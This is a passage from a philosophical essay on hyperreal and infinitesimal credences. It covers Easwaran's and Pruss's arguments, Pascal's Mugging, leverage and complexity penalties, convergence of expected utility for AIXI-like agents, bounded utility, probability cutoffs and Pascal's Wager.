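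A more precise sensor wouldn't reveal whether the pointer had stopped in C₀, because every arc, however short, contains infinitely many points both in C₀ and outside it. Similarly, no finite number of tosses can confirm H₁ or H₂, although a single tail after the first toss would refute both.

*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* concedes that such events may have no physical meaning, but points out that philosophers introduced infinitesimal probabilities to handle idealized cases like these. If we dismiss the cases as unrealistic, we also lose the reason for using infinitesimals. This seems right for an agent that only needs to predict its sensor readings.

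The choice could still matter if the agent reasons about infinite payoffs. Suppose one copy of a program starts at the first toss and another starts a second later, at the second toss. Each uses Ord's method and numbers the tosses from its own start. A ticket pays 2^ω dollars if every toss from the second onward lands heads. The first copy's credence in this is 2/2^ω, so it values the ticket at $2. The second copy's credence is 1/2^ω, so it values the same ticket at $1, even though the first toss gives neither copy any evidence about the later ones.

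If the second copy owned the ticket, it would gladly sell it to the first for $1.50. The designers could prevent the disagreement by making both copies count from the same toss, but they would have to choose which toss. If both copies had credence 0 in the run of heads, they would agree that the ticket was worth nothing.

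## Whether infinitesimal credences say more than an agent believes

An agent with hyperreal credences has an exact infinitesimal credence that a dart will hit any given point on a dartboard, perhaps 1/ω rather than 2/ω. It is hard to see what in a person's brain or a program's memory could make one of these values right and the other wrong, and Easwaran argues that nothing could. He agrees that an agent can consider one event of credence 0 more likely than another, but he thinks hyperreals add distinctions that no physical agent's credences contain.

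### Why calculation gives endless heads no value

Easwaran first tries to calculate an infinitesimal credence for an endless run of heads. Suppose someone tosses a coin at seconds 1, 2, 3 and so on, and also at every infinite hypernatural second. For any infinite N, the credence that the first N tosses all land heads is 1/2^N. If they do, every toss at an ordinary second lands heads, so the credence in heads at every ordinary second must be at least 1/2^N. But for any infinitesimal δ, there is an infinite N for which 1/2^N is greater than δ. The credence would therefore have to be larger than every infinitesimal but smaller than every positive real number, and no such hyperreal exists.

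The problem is that the set of ordinary natural numbers is external, meaning that the transfer principle doesn't cover it. Sets and functions that the principle does cover are called internal. In the construction from sequences, the internal sets are those represented by a sequence of ordinary sets. The set of ordinary natural numbers contains 1, and it contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, but it leaves out the infinite hypernaturals. By transfer, no internal set can have all three properties. Calculation within the hyperreals therefore gives a value to "the first N tosses land heads" but not to "every ordinary toss lands heads".

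The NAP axioms give an endless run of heads an infinitesimal probability, but its value depends on which map J we choose. Easwaran's main argument is against values that someone assigns in this way.

### From physical facts to credences

The argument has four premises. ZF is the standard set of axioms for set theory without the axiom of choice.

1. The physical facts fix an agent's credences. Some function takes a complete mathematical description of the physical world, an agent and a proposition, and returns the agent's credence in that proposition.
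2. This function is not so complex that ZF leaves its existence open.
3. Real numbers can describe every physical quantity.
4. ZF leaves open whether any function takes real inputs to hyperreal outputs.

Easwaran concludes that no physical agent has a hyperreal credence in a proposition that we can state without mentioning hyperreals or something similar.

The fourth premise rests on a link between hyperreals and irregular sets. Transfer extends each set of natural numbers to a set of hypernaturals. For any infinite hypernatural H, the sets whose extensions contain H form a free ultrafilter. If we write each set as a string of binary digits, representing a real number between 0 and 1, the ultrafilter becomes a set of real numbers too irregular to have a length. Results by Robert Solovay and Hugh Woodin show that, if certain very large infinite sets exist, ZF is consistent with every set of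 real numbers having a length. If every set did have a length, there would be no hyperreals for the function to return.

Easwaran supports the second premise with the idea that a computer could simulate any mental process. ZF can prove that every computable function exists, and many uncomputable ones, such as the function that solves the halting problem. *Fermat, Leibniz, Euler, and the gang* (2014) objects that ZF is a poor test of what science may use, because it can't prove that length is countably additive. ZF allows the real line to be a countable union of countable sets, each of length 0. But Easwaran's premise concerns which functions exist, and ZF does prove that a function giving every interval its length exists. The objection has more force against Easwaran himself, who had defended countable additivity in earlier work, as *On mathematical realism and the applicability of hyperreals*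 (Bottazzi, Kanovei and colleagues, 2019) points out.

The third premise would fail if, say, the voltage across a synapse could take hyperreal values. Easwaran doubts this would save regularity. If the points of a dartboard also had hyperreal coordinates, the credence in an exact hit would have to be smaller than every infinitesimal in that system. *Fermat, Leibniz, Euler, and the gang* also challenges the premise. Instruments record only finitely many digits, so rational numbers can describe every measured quantity, and by Easwaran's standard most real-valued credences would be surplus too.

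Easwaran argues that a good idealization removes a limit, as when physicists ignore friction, while hyperreals add something that was never there. This distinction seems right for computers. With more memory, a program can store a credence of 1/π more accurately, but the infinitesimals 1/ω and 2/ω both round to 0 however many digits it keeps.

The first three premises look safe for an agent whose whole state is a finite string of bits, provided we know how its code turns the string into credences. The fourth is true only of hyperreals with full transfer, and Easwaran says his conclusion doesn't cover other infinitesimals. ZF proves that the fractions of polynomials in ε exist, and a program can store 3/4 − ε as a pair of coefficients. So the argument rules out a full set of NAP credences for a program, but not infinitesimal credences of this simpler kind. It's still unclear what would make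 the stored pair stand for 3/4 − ε rather than 3/4 − 10ε.

### Whether anyone can name a hyperreal

Easwaran presents his argument as a sharper version of Hájek's complaint that infinitesimal probabilities are "ineffable" because nobody can say which infinitesimal a proposition gets. *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (Bottazzi and Katz 2020) quotes Pruss, another critic of infinitesimal credences, as admitting that this complaint is "unsuccessful". In 2004 Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah explicitly defined a particular hyperreal field, using a whole collection of ultrafilters to avoid having to pick one. Proving that the definition succeeds still requires the axiom of choice, but the definition itself contains no arbitrary selection.

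We can sometimes also specify a hyperreal field by giving its size and requiring it to be saturated. A hyperreal field of infinite size κ is saturated if every list of fewer than κ conditions has a solution in the field whenever every finite part of the list does. For some sizes κ, all saturated hyperreal fields of that size have the same structure, so we can speak of "the" saturated field of size κ.

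These results only partly answer Hájek, because defining a field doesn't determine which of its members is an agent's credence. Easwaran considers the surreal numbers more promising, and they do single out ω. But *Fermat, Leibniz, Euler, and the gang* replies that the usual theory of the surreals assumes an even stronger form of the axiom of choice, so that theory does no better by Easwaran's own test.

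### Different infinitesimals, same choices

Pruss's own objection is that even a well-defined field doesn't determine which infinitesimal a possibility should get. Bottazzi and Katz (2020) discuss his example of two spinners in *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes*. Suppose the agent's credence that the first spinner will stop at any given angle is ε. The second works the same way but then doubles the angle. It shows 90 degrees only if its pointer first stops at 45 or 225, so the agent's credence in that result is 2ε. Both spinners are uniform, so uniformity alone can't determine whether a point should get ε or 2ε.

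Pruss also proves a general result. Take any hyperreal credence function P and a positive real number α, and define

P_α(A) = st(P(A)) + α × [P(A) − st(P(A))].

This keeps the real part of each credence and multiplies the infinitesimal part by α. For example, suppose a disk is one quarter red and three quarters blue. An agent models its rim as 4N equally spaced points, where N is an infinite hypernatural number, and gives each point a credence of ε = 1/(4N). The two borders between the colors are single points, which leaves N − 1 red points and 3N − 1 blue ones. If utility goes by dollars, rescaling with α = 10 gives:

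| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in red | 1/4 − ε | 1/4 − 10ε |
| Credence in blue | 3/4 − ε | 3/4 − 10ε |
| Credence in a border | 2ε | 20ε |
| Expected utility of $3 on red | 3/4 − 3ε | 3/4 − 30ε |
| Expected utility of $1 on blue | 3/4 − ε | 3/4 − 10ε |
| Expected utility of $1 on blue or a border | 3/4 + ε | 3/4 + 10ε |

Both functions rank the last bet highest and the bet on red lowest. Rescaling never changes the order of acts, because expected utility is a sum of credences multiplied by real numbers. Rescaling therefore keeps the real part of an act's expected utility and multiplies the infinitesimal part by α. A real difference between two acts stays real, and an infinitesimal difference becomes α times as large.

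The result covers every act with finitely many possible payoffs, each with a real-valued utility. It also holds after the agent learns anything to which it gave positive credence. It doesn't cover infinitesimal utilities or acts with infinitely many different payoffs. With infinite utilities, the two functions can lead to different choices.

But rescaling does change some beliefs. Suppose the agent believes two spins are independent, so its credence that both stop at a given point is ε². Rescaling turns ε into 10ε and ε² into 10ε². The rescaled credence that the second spin stops at the point is then 10ε, but given that the first spin stopped there, it is 10ε²/(10ε) = ε. This makes the first spin evidence about the second, so an agent that is sure the spins are independent has a reason to reject the rescaled function.

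Pruss's second theorem avoids this problem by using automorphisms, which rearrange the numbers in a field while preserving all sums and products. In the system of fractions of polynomials in ε, replacing ε everywhere by 10ε is an automorphism that fixes every real number. It turns ε² into 100ε², so the spins remain independent. Pruss proves that suitable hyperreal fields have uncountably many automorphisms that fix the reals. Applying one of them to a NAP function produces a function that gives the same comparisons and still satisfies the theory's limit axiom.

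### The reply from transfer

Bottazzi and Katz accept both theorems but object that the new functions are external. In a finite set, the probability of the whole is the sum of the probabilities of its members. By transfer, every internal probability function on a hyperfinite set has the same property. The agent's original function has it, since the probabilities of the 4N points, ε each, add up to 1. With α = 10, they add up to 10 while the whole rim still has probability 1, so the new function is not internal. Automorphisms of the hyperreals other than the identity are also external, because the identity is the only automorphism of the real numbers and, by transfer, the only internal automorphism of the hyperreals.

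They conclude that for a fixed hyperfinite set of points, only one internal function gives every point the same probability. They answer the two-spinner example similarly. If the doubling device's results lie on a dial with 4N points, its pointer needs a dial with 8N points. Each result then has probability 2/(8N) = 1/(4N), the same as on the first spinner. But this relies on giving the two pointers different dials. If a single pointer drove both displays, each point would have probability 1/(8N) on the plain display and 1/(4N) on the doubled one, so the difference would return.

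Transfer gives mathematicians a good reason to prefer the original function, because calculations with infinite sums depend on transfer, but it doesn't show that the agent's beliefs single out that function. Suppose a second agent models the colored disk with 40N points instead of 4N. Its function is also internal. It gives red a credence of 1/4 − ε/10, blue 3/4 − ε/10 and the borders ε/5, which are the first agent's credences rescaled with α = 1/10. The two agents make the same choices among ordinary bets on the colors and borders. Nothing about the disk favors 4N points over 40N, so the reply moves the arbitrary choice from the function to the number of points.

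In their later history of the dispute, Bottazzi and Katz answer Parker's charge that infinitesimal probabilities have "excess structure" by pointing out that in theories like SPOT, the infinitesimals are already among the real numbers. In a related theory, a finite set F contains every standard real number, so an agent can give each of them the credence 1/|F|, where |F| is the number of members of F, without adding new numbers. But F is as arbitrary as N, since adding one more member would change every credence. Easwaran's argument also still seems to apply, because in these theories any function that ordinary set theory can define takes standard inputs to standard outputs, so it couldn't take a standard description of an agent to an infinitesimal credence.

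### Too many possibilities for any one field

A different argument aims to show that no fixed number system can satisfy regularity in every case. Pruss (2012) states the result in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, and Hofweber gives a simple proof in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*. With three possibilities, a regular agent needs four different credences for the sets ∅, {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, because each set adds a possibility with positive credence. Suppose that the agent's credences come from a field with κ numbers and that there are more than κ possibilities. The axiom of choice lets us put the possibilities in order. For each possibility, take the set of all those that come before it. Of any two such sets, one contains the other and at least one more possibility, so it must have a higher credence. The agent therefore needs more than κ different credences,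 but the field has only κ numbers.

There are no more hyperreals built from sequences than there are real numbers, so there are too few of them if there is one possibility for every set of real numbers. A larger field would have enough numbers for that case but too few for some larger set of possibilities.

Hofweber replies that we don't have to use the same field for every set of possibilities. The natural numbers can measure the size of finite collections, even though none of them measures the size of the collection of all natural numbers. Similarly, we can choose a field that is large enough for the possibilities we are considering. He cites proofs that a suitable hyperreal field always exists, and that its regular probability function can be within an infinitesimal of any given real-valued one. Hájek had objected that a theory with this freedom would look very different from Kolmogorov's.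 Hofweber answers that, if we require only finite additivity, we can keep the other axioms and let the range of values depend on the possibilities.

This seems to defeat the claim that regularity is unattainable, although an agent that discovers new possibilities may have to move all its credences to a larger field. Even the universe of all sets is not too large for regularity. In *Sets and Probability*, Brickhill and Horsten (2019) construct functions that give every set the same infinitesimal probability of being picked. The functions depend on an ultrafilter, and they think it would be unreasonable to insist that only one is correct. Under some ultrafilters, any infinite set is infinitely less likely to contain the pick than a set of larger cardinality.

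The cardinality argument doesn't affect an agent that expresses its propositions as finite strings of symbols. There are only countably many strings, so we can list the propositions the agent considers possible, pick a possibility in which each one is true, and give these possibilities the real weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The agent is then regular without infinitesimals.

### Using a function without believing every detail

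Easwaran accepts that hyperreals can be useful tools. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock, for example, use them to construct real-valued probability functions without claiming that anyone has infinitesimal degrees of belief. Bottazzi and colleagues argue that most applied mathematics works this way. They draw on the philosopher Penelope Maddy, who holds that scientists build abstract models and then ask in what respects the models correspond to the world. The correspondence is rarely exact. Even the natural numbers form an infinite structure that may match nothing physical.

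A defender of infinitesimal credences can therefore say that a hyperreal function represents an agent's beliefs even if not every detail of it corresponds to something the agent believes. The obvious way to separate the beliefs from the other details is to consider all the functions that fit the agent equally well and keep only what they have in common. Pruss suggests that a family of hyperreal functions might escape his objection. For the colored disk, all the rescaled functions give positive credence to the pointer stopping on a border, make it twice as likely to stop on either border as on a particular one, and rank $1 on blue above $3 on red. They differ only in the size of the infinitesimals.

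In a fair lottery over the natural numbers, the functions also rank some choices differently. Kremer (2014), in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*, discusses the familiar case in which it depends on the ultrafilter whether the odd tickets are exactly as likely to win as the even ones or infinitesimally more likely. An agent that relies only on the rankings shared by all the functions could not judge whether $1 on odd is better than $1 on even or just as good.

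This defense makes infinitesimals harmless but also less necessary. An ordered list of two real-valued functions ranks ordinary bets on the disk the same way. The first function assigns 1/4 to red and 3/4 to blue, and the second assigns 1/2 to blue and 1/2 to the borders. We could say that this agent has credence 0 in the borders plus some further information, or that it has a positive credence in them smaller than any positive real number. Easwaran calls the choice between such descriptions "a relatively empty terminological question".

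## Offers of huge but finite rewards

The exact size of an infinitesimal credence makes no difference to ordinary bets, but the difference between an infinitesimal credence and a very small real one matters a great deal. An agent with a very small real credence in a promise will pay for it if the promised reward is large enough, while an agent with an infinitesimal credence will refuse however large the finite reward is. Infinitesimals could therefore protect an agent from strangers who promise enormous rewards without evidence. However, it is hard to justify giving such a promise an infinitesimal credence, and an agent that does so may also ignore evidence it should take seriously.

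### The mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people if refused. A person would probably dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI that calculates the probability of every scenario, because even a minute chance of so many deaths could outweigh every other consideration.

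Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the threat into an offer. Its Pascal values the money in his wallet as much as one happy day, and values every further happy day equally. The mugger offers to bring back ten times the money tomorrow, then 2,000 times. Pascal refuses the larger offer too, because he finds it even harder to believe. When the mugger asks, Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then promises 10¹⁸ happy days, which are worth 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days in expectation, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

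Suppose an agent must pay 5 units of utility for a promised reward of N, and its credence that the mugger will deliver is the same for every N:

| Credence | Expected gain from paying | When the agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | Never |
| A positive real number p | pN − 5 | When N is greater than 5/p |
| An infinitesimal ε | εN − 5 | Only when N is greater than 5/ε, which is infinite |

An agent with Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶ pays once the promised reward exceeds 5 × 10¹⁶. If its credence is infinitesimal instead, it refuses any offer of a finite reward, though it could still accept an offer of an infinite one.

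The agent can refuse every promise of a finite reward N without using infinitesimals if its credence in the promise can fall as N grows. For example, if its credence that the mugger will deliver N is 1/N, its expected gain from paying 5 is always 1 − 5 = −4.

### Promises that break ties

An infinitesimal credence lets a stranger influence the agent when two options are otherwise exactly equal. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a free $1 bet on heads and a free $1 bet on tails, and a stranger promises it N units of utility for choosing tails. If the agent has an infinitesimal credence ε in the promise, it chooses tails, because εN is positive. If its credence is 0, it remains indifferent, and the dominance rule doesn't break the tie because each bet can win when the other loses.

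Choosing tails does not lower the agent's ordinary expected utility, but the mugging still works when the options are tied, because whoever names the largest number controls the choice. If another stranger promises 2N for choosing heads, and the agent finds both promises equally credible, it switches to heads. The strangers lose this control if one option is better by even a cent.

### Where an infinitesimal credence could come from

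Solomonoff's prior gives the mugger's claim a positive real credence, not an infinitesimal one. If the claim takes K bits to specify, its weight is 2^(−K).

This weight may still be small enough to offset the promised reward in some offers. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky considers a mugger who offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A full description of the mugger's powers, motives and home universe might well need more than 332 bits, which would give the claim a weight below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The offer would then be worth less than about one life in expectation.

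The same reply fails for a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. For the reply to work, the description would have to be more than a googol bits long, but a short program can calculate a googolplex. Short programs can also calculate far larger numbers. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑3 is 3³ = 27, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷ (about 7.6 trillion), and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion 3s. Yudkowsky's original threat used 3↑↑↑↑3. He thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the problem, because he would willingly give the mugger's claim a credence below 10⁻¹⁸.

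Suppose an agent gives positive credence to every computable hypothesis that fits its evidence, and some computable function gives a positive lower bound for each of these credences. Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that if such an agent has a computable utility function, its expected utilities converge if and only if that function is bounded.

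In simplified form, the proof lists all programs and lets B(n) be the largest payoff that the first n produce. For any computable function, B(n) is larger than the function's value for infinitely many n. Otherwise, a program could use the function to calculate a limit on its own output and then output something larger. Let q be a computable function such that q(n) is at least 1 divided by the credence of each of the first n hypotheses. Whenever B(n) is larger than q(n), one of the first n hypotheses has a payoff larger than 1 divided by its credence, so it contributes more than 1 to the expected utility. There are infinitely many such hypotheses, so the sum can't converge.

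De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents like AIXI that act repeatedly and whose utility depends on what they perceive. If such an agent has a computable utility function with no upper limit, every policy has an infinite or undefined expected utility. This happens even without a mugger, because the agent's hypotheses already include the huge payoffs.

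The theorem doesn't apply to infinitesimal credences, because they have no positive rational lower bound. But the designers would have to decide which hypotheses should get them, since complexity alone gives every computable hypothesis a positive real weight. Multiplying the weights of all the suspicious hypotheses by an infinitesimal ε might not be enough. If their payoffs add up to an infinite total, ε times that total could be infinitesimal, finite or infinite. The agent would refuse each offer on its own, but the offers together could still dominate its choices.

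*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Its Pascal says his credence could be as low as "infinitesimally above zero". The mugger asks what this means and demands a nonzero lower bound. An infinitesimal is nonzero, so a Pascal who knew about hyperreals could have named one and kept his wallet. The mugger makes a better objection later, when Pascal proposes credences that shrink faster than the promised rewards grow. He calls this ad hoc, because Pascal's only reason for adopting these credences is that they let him refuse. The same objection applies to an infinitesimal credence chosen for that reason.

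### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky's Muggle has a credence so low that no evidence can overcome it. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the Muggle refuses because the chance of being able to help so many people seems to be about one in a googolplex. The Muggle still refuses after the mugger's clothes turn into robes full of tiny galaxies and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky.

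The Muggle's reasoning is correct given the starting credence. To make the promise about as likely as not, the evidence would have to be a googolplex times more likely if the promise is true than if it is false. That is more than a googol bits of evidence, while the human brain gets roughly a million bits a second from the eyes. Also, the chance that the Muggle's neurons have randomly rearranged to fake the whole experience is greater than one in a googolplex. The Muggle can come to believe that the mugger has magical powers, but not that he will use them to save a googolplex people.

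A few days later, a colleague shows the Muggle some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If the equations are right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. Anyone who could prevent human extinction now could then affect them all, so the Muggle has to reject the equations, however well they fit. This seems worse than refusing the mugger, since the theory is well supported and nobody is asking for money.

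The Muggle's credence is a tiny real number, despite the phrase "infinitesimal priors" in the post's subtitle, so enough evidence could in principle raise it. An infinitesimal credence would stay infinitesimal after any finite amount of such evidence, even in a machine whose sensors took in a googol bits a second.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a principled reason for credence in a promise to shrink as the promised reward grows. If one person can decide the fate of N others, there are N powerless people for every powerful one. Before considering any evidence about which position it is in, an agent should therefore assign a probability of only about 1/N to being the powerful one. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. His version lets up to ten people share responsibility for an event and up to ten events determine a person's fate, so the probability can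 be as high as 100/N.

With a starting credence of 1/N, the size of the promise cancels out. Suppose the agent values each life at 1 unit and sees evidence that is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. Paying then has an expected value of about

(10⁹/N) × N = 10⁹ lives.

The agent refuses to pay 5 units before the sky opens but pays afterward, even though it is still almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this state of mind odd but less stupid than ignoring the sky. An agent with a fixed infinitesimal credence ε would keep refusing, because 10⁹εN is infinitesimal for every finite N.

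An agent can still believe that it has great influence under the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that this life depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, which a person could get by looking around a room.

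The leverage penalty isn't enough by itself. If an agent gives credence 1/N to a promise of N for every N, each possible promise adds 1 to its expected utility, and 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no finite total. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. The total is then

Σ 2^(−K) × (1/N) × N = Σ 2^(−K),

which is at most 1. He calls this his best idea for a prior that would let an AI's expected utilities converge.

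Hanson's argument counts people, so it doesn't cover Bostrom's mugger, who promises happy days to just one person. Yudkowsky suggests counting events in a causal network instead, which could also cover one very long life. Even this wouldn't protect a program whose utility is a number stored in its memory, because someone could promise to write 3↑↑↑3 there, which would take only a few symbols and affect very few events.

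Yudkowsky also proposes that the agent question its prior when it sees strong evidence for something it considered absurdly improbable. A reasoner with limited computing power is more likely to have miscalculated the prior than to have witnessed something so improbable. The mugger objects that if the agent knows it would change its mind after seeing the sky open, its credence should already be higher. Yudkowsky replies that real evidence can reveal a mistake that imagined evidence can't. He admits that the rule is underspecified. An agent could use the same rule to abandon an infinitesimal credence, but it would then be learning by a method other than conditionalization.

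### Other muggers

Hiller and Hasan prefer the solution that the possible rewards cancel out. They think that for every unlikely scenario in which Pascal gets a vast reward for paying, there is an equally likely one in which he gets the same reward for refusing. They add that a being with such powers would have little need for Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's request is evidence against his story.

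Yudkowsky rejects this kind of reply because nothing guarantees that the two sides cancel exactly. If the credences assigned to them differ by only 10⁻³⁰, a promise of 10³² units still gives one side an advantage of 100 units in expected value. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one side than from the other. That may be true of a person with only a vague sense of the probabilities, but a program that calculates both sides separately will probably find some difference, and a large enough promise will make it decisive.

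### The devil's trades

The difficulty doesn't depend on strange claims or on expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 10⁻²¹, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

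Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory would give up any certain payoff, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of some much larger finite payoff.
- A timid theory sometimes refuses to accept a tiny reduction in the probability of a payoff, however much larger the payoff would become.
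- A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

Infinitesimal credences don't solve this problem, because every ticket has a positive real probability of paying, and no finite number of 0.1% reductions can make that probability infinitesimal. An agent with unbounded utility could have an infinitesimal credence in every mugger's promise and still make all 50,000 trades with a devil it trusted. To stop the trades without giving up transitivity, the agent has to be timid.

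### Bounded utility

One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility. If no outcome is worth more than M, an agent with credence p in the mugger's claim refuses every offer as long as pM is less than 5. With p = 10⁻¹⁶, a limit of 10¹² makes the best possible promise worth only 0.0001 units. A limit of 10²⁰ would make it worth 10,000, and the agent would pay. So the limit must be low enough for the agent's actual credences.

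De Blanc calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest way to make expected utilities converge, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent has a best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that should act eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. This can happen with bounded utility, for example if acting at step t is worth 1 − 1/t and never acting is worth 0. The paper avoids the problem by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future have very little effect on utility.

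Beckstead and Thomas describe several costs of a limit. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life is already very close to the maximum. An agent then has to choose between two prospects that depend on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The agent may choose A, because the extra second of misery matters more to it than the extra 10⁸⁰ years. If its utility depends on the total good in the universe, its choices can also depend on what happens in distant places it can't affect. It might see little value in ending extreme poverty on Earth if enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies.

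A limit on value doesn't stop the agent from betting on unlikely outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records show an equally happy past. If the records are right, the world's total value is already close to the maximum, so modest benefits for everyone alive add almost nothing. The agent may prefer to help a few people in the very unlikely case that the records are fake, because there is much room for improvement only in that case.

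### Ignoring small probabilities

The other common defense is to leave utilities alone and ignore outcomes that are too unlikely. Nicholas J. J. Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to consider outcomes with arbitrarily low probability. An agent with a cutoff of one in a trillion, for example, would ignore the mugger's promise if it gave the promise a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, whatever the reward.

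Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists some problems with treating improbable states as if they had probability zero. If two risks are both below the cutoff, the agent is indifferent between them, even if one is much more likely or would be much worse. The results can also depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out at any of quadrillions of instants. The chance for each instant is negligible, but Pascal shouldn't ignore the combined chance.

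In the preprint *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes that an AI agent ignore any hypothesis less likely than a complete failure of its own reasoning or perception, because such a failure would better explain any apparent evidence for the hypothesis. The agent would estimate the probability of failing this way, perhaps through a hardware fault, corrupted software or deception, and use it as a cutoff. For a well-designed system, it might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less. A group of independent agents could use a lower cutoff, because a majority would be less likely to fail at once. Razdan reports no experiments and leaves tests in simulated environments with deceptive actors to future work.

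Razdan considers the objection that an agent might ignore a real but very unlikely disaster, such as a nuclear meltdown. He replies that most such risks are far more likely than a complete failure of the agent, and that specialists can use different cutoffs to assess the rest.

A more basic problem is that evidence can make a hypothesis more likely than a malfunction even if it started out far less likely. Before 100 tosses of a fair coin, each sequence has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. After watching the tosses, the agent should be confident which sequence occurred. A malfunction could have produced the same observation, but it could equally have produced an observation of any other sequence, so it isn't a better explanation. Razdan's argument is stronger when applied to the mugger's claim, because a fraud or a malfunction may produce much the same experiences as a real miracle.

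The coin also limits how high the cutoff can be. As Razdan describes Smith's proposal, the cutoff can't be higher than the probability of the most likely outcome, or the agent would ignore every outcome. For the 100 tosses, the cutoff can be at most 8 × 10⁻³¹, far below the 10⁻¹⁰ that the agent's failure rate would require.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version, tail discounting, which in effect gives extreme outcomes infinitesimal weight. An outcome counts as extreme if the probability of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the cutoff. The agent compares its options by their expected value given that the outcome isn't extreme, and uses the extreme outcomes only to break ties.

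The infinitesimal here is the weight the agent gives the mugger's promise in its decisions, not its credence in the promise. That credence stays an ordinary real number, so evidence can raise it. Once it is above the cutoff, the promise counts in full. Unlike the Muggle, the agent can accept the dark energy equations if the data support them.

But if utility is unbounded, a mugger with enough evidence to push the probability of his offer just above the cutoff can demand anything. If the cutoff is 0.00001, for example, the agent would give up any certain payoff for a 0.000011 chance of a sufficiently large one. Just below the cutoff, the agent gives large payoffs too little weight. It ranks a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives no higher than a chance of creating a single one, even if the probability of the single life is greater by only two trillionths of a percent.

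## Pascal's Wager with an infinitesimal credence

An agent with an infinitesimal credence in a stranger's promise can refuse every finite reward, but Blaise Pascal's original wager offers an infinite one. Pascal, a 17th-century mathematician, argued that people who can't tell whether God exists should still take up a religious life, because they would give up something finite and might gain eternal happiness. An infinitesimal credence could give an agent a reason to decline by making the expected value of the infinite reward finite, but only if the infinitesimal is small enough and the reward is represented in a way that allows this.

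### A tie between every possible act

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reconstructs the argument from a table of utilities and two further premises, that a rational agent has a positive, non-infinitesimal credence in God and that it maximizes expected utility. To wager for God is to adopt a way of life that fosters belief. Suppose this costs 5 units of utility if God doesn't exist:

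| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | −5 |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 |

Any other finite numbers would do in place of −5 and the zeros. The symbol ∞ stands for a single infinite value that stays the same when an agent adds a real number to it or multiplies it by a positive one. For any positive real credence p in God, the expected utility of wagering is therefore

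p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (−5) = ∞,

while the expected utility of not wagering is 0. A credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gives the same result as a credence of 1/2.

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, develops an objection from Antony Duff and Richard Jeffrey. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this strategy is 1/2 × ∞ + 1/2 × 0 = ∞, the same as that of wagering outright. Wagering only if a die lands six, or only if a particular lottery ticket wins, also has infinite expected utility. So Pascal's premises don't require the agent to wager.

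Regularity extends the tie to every act if credences are real numbers. An agent that goes out for a beer instead might still end up wagering for God, and a regular agent must give this possibility a positive credence, so having a beer also has infinite expected utility. Even if the agent's credence that Pascal's table is correct is only 10⁻⁵⁰, every act still has infinite expected utility, and the agent can't use expected utility to choose between them.

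George Schlesinger proposed breaking such ties by choosing the act with the highest probability of the infinite reward. This gives the answer Pascal wanted, but Roy Sorensen objected that the rule is ad hoc. In *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, Monton replies differently. If the coin lands tails, the agent faces the same decision again, so it has the same reason to toss again, and sooner or later the coin will land heads. Robertson answered with a series of dice that have 4, 9, 16 and more sides, where the agent wagers if any of them lands on 1. The probability that none does is

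3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2.

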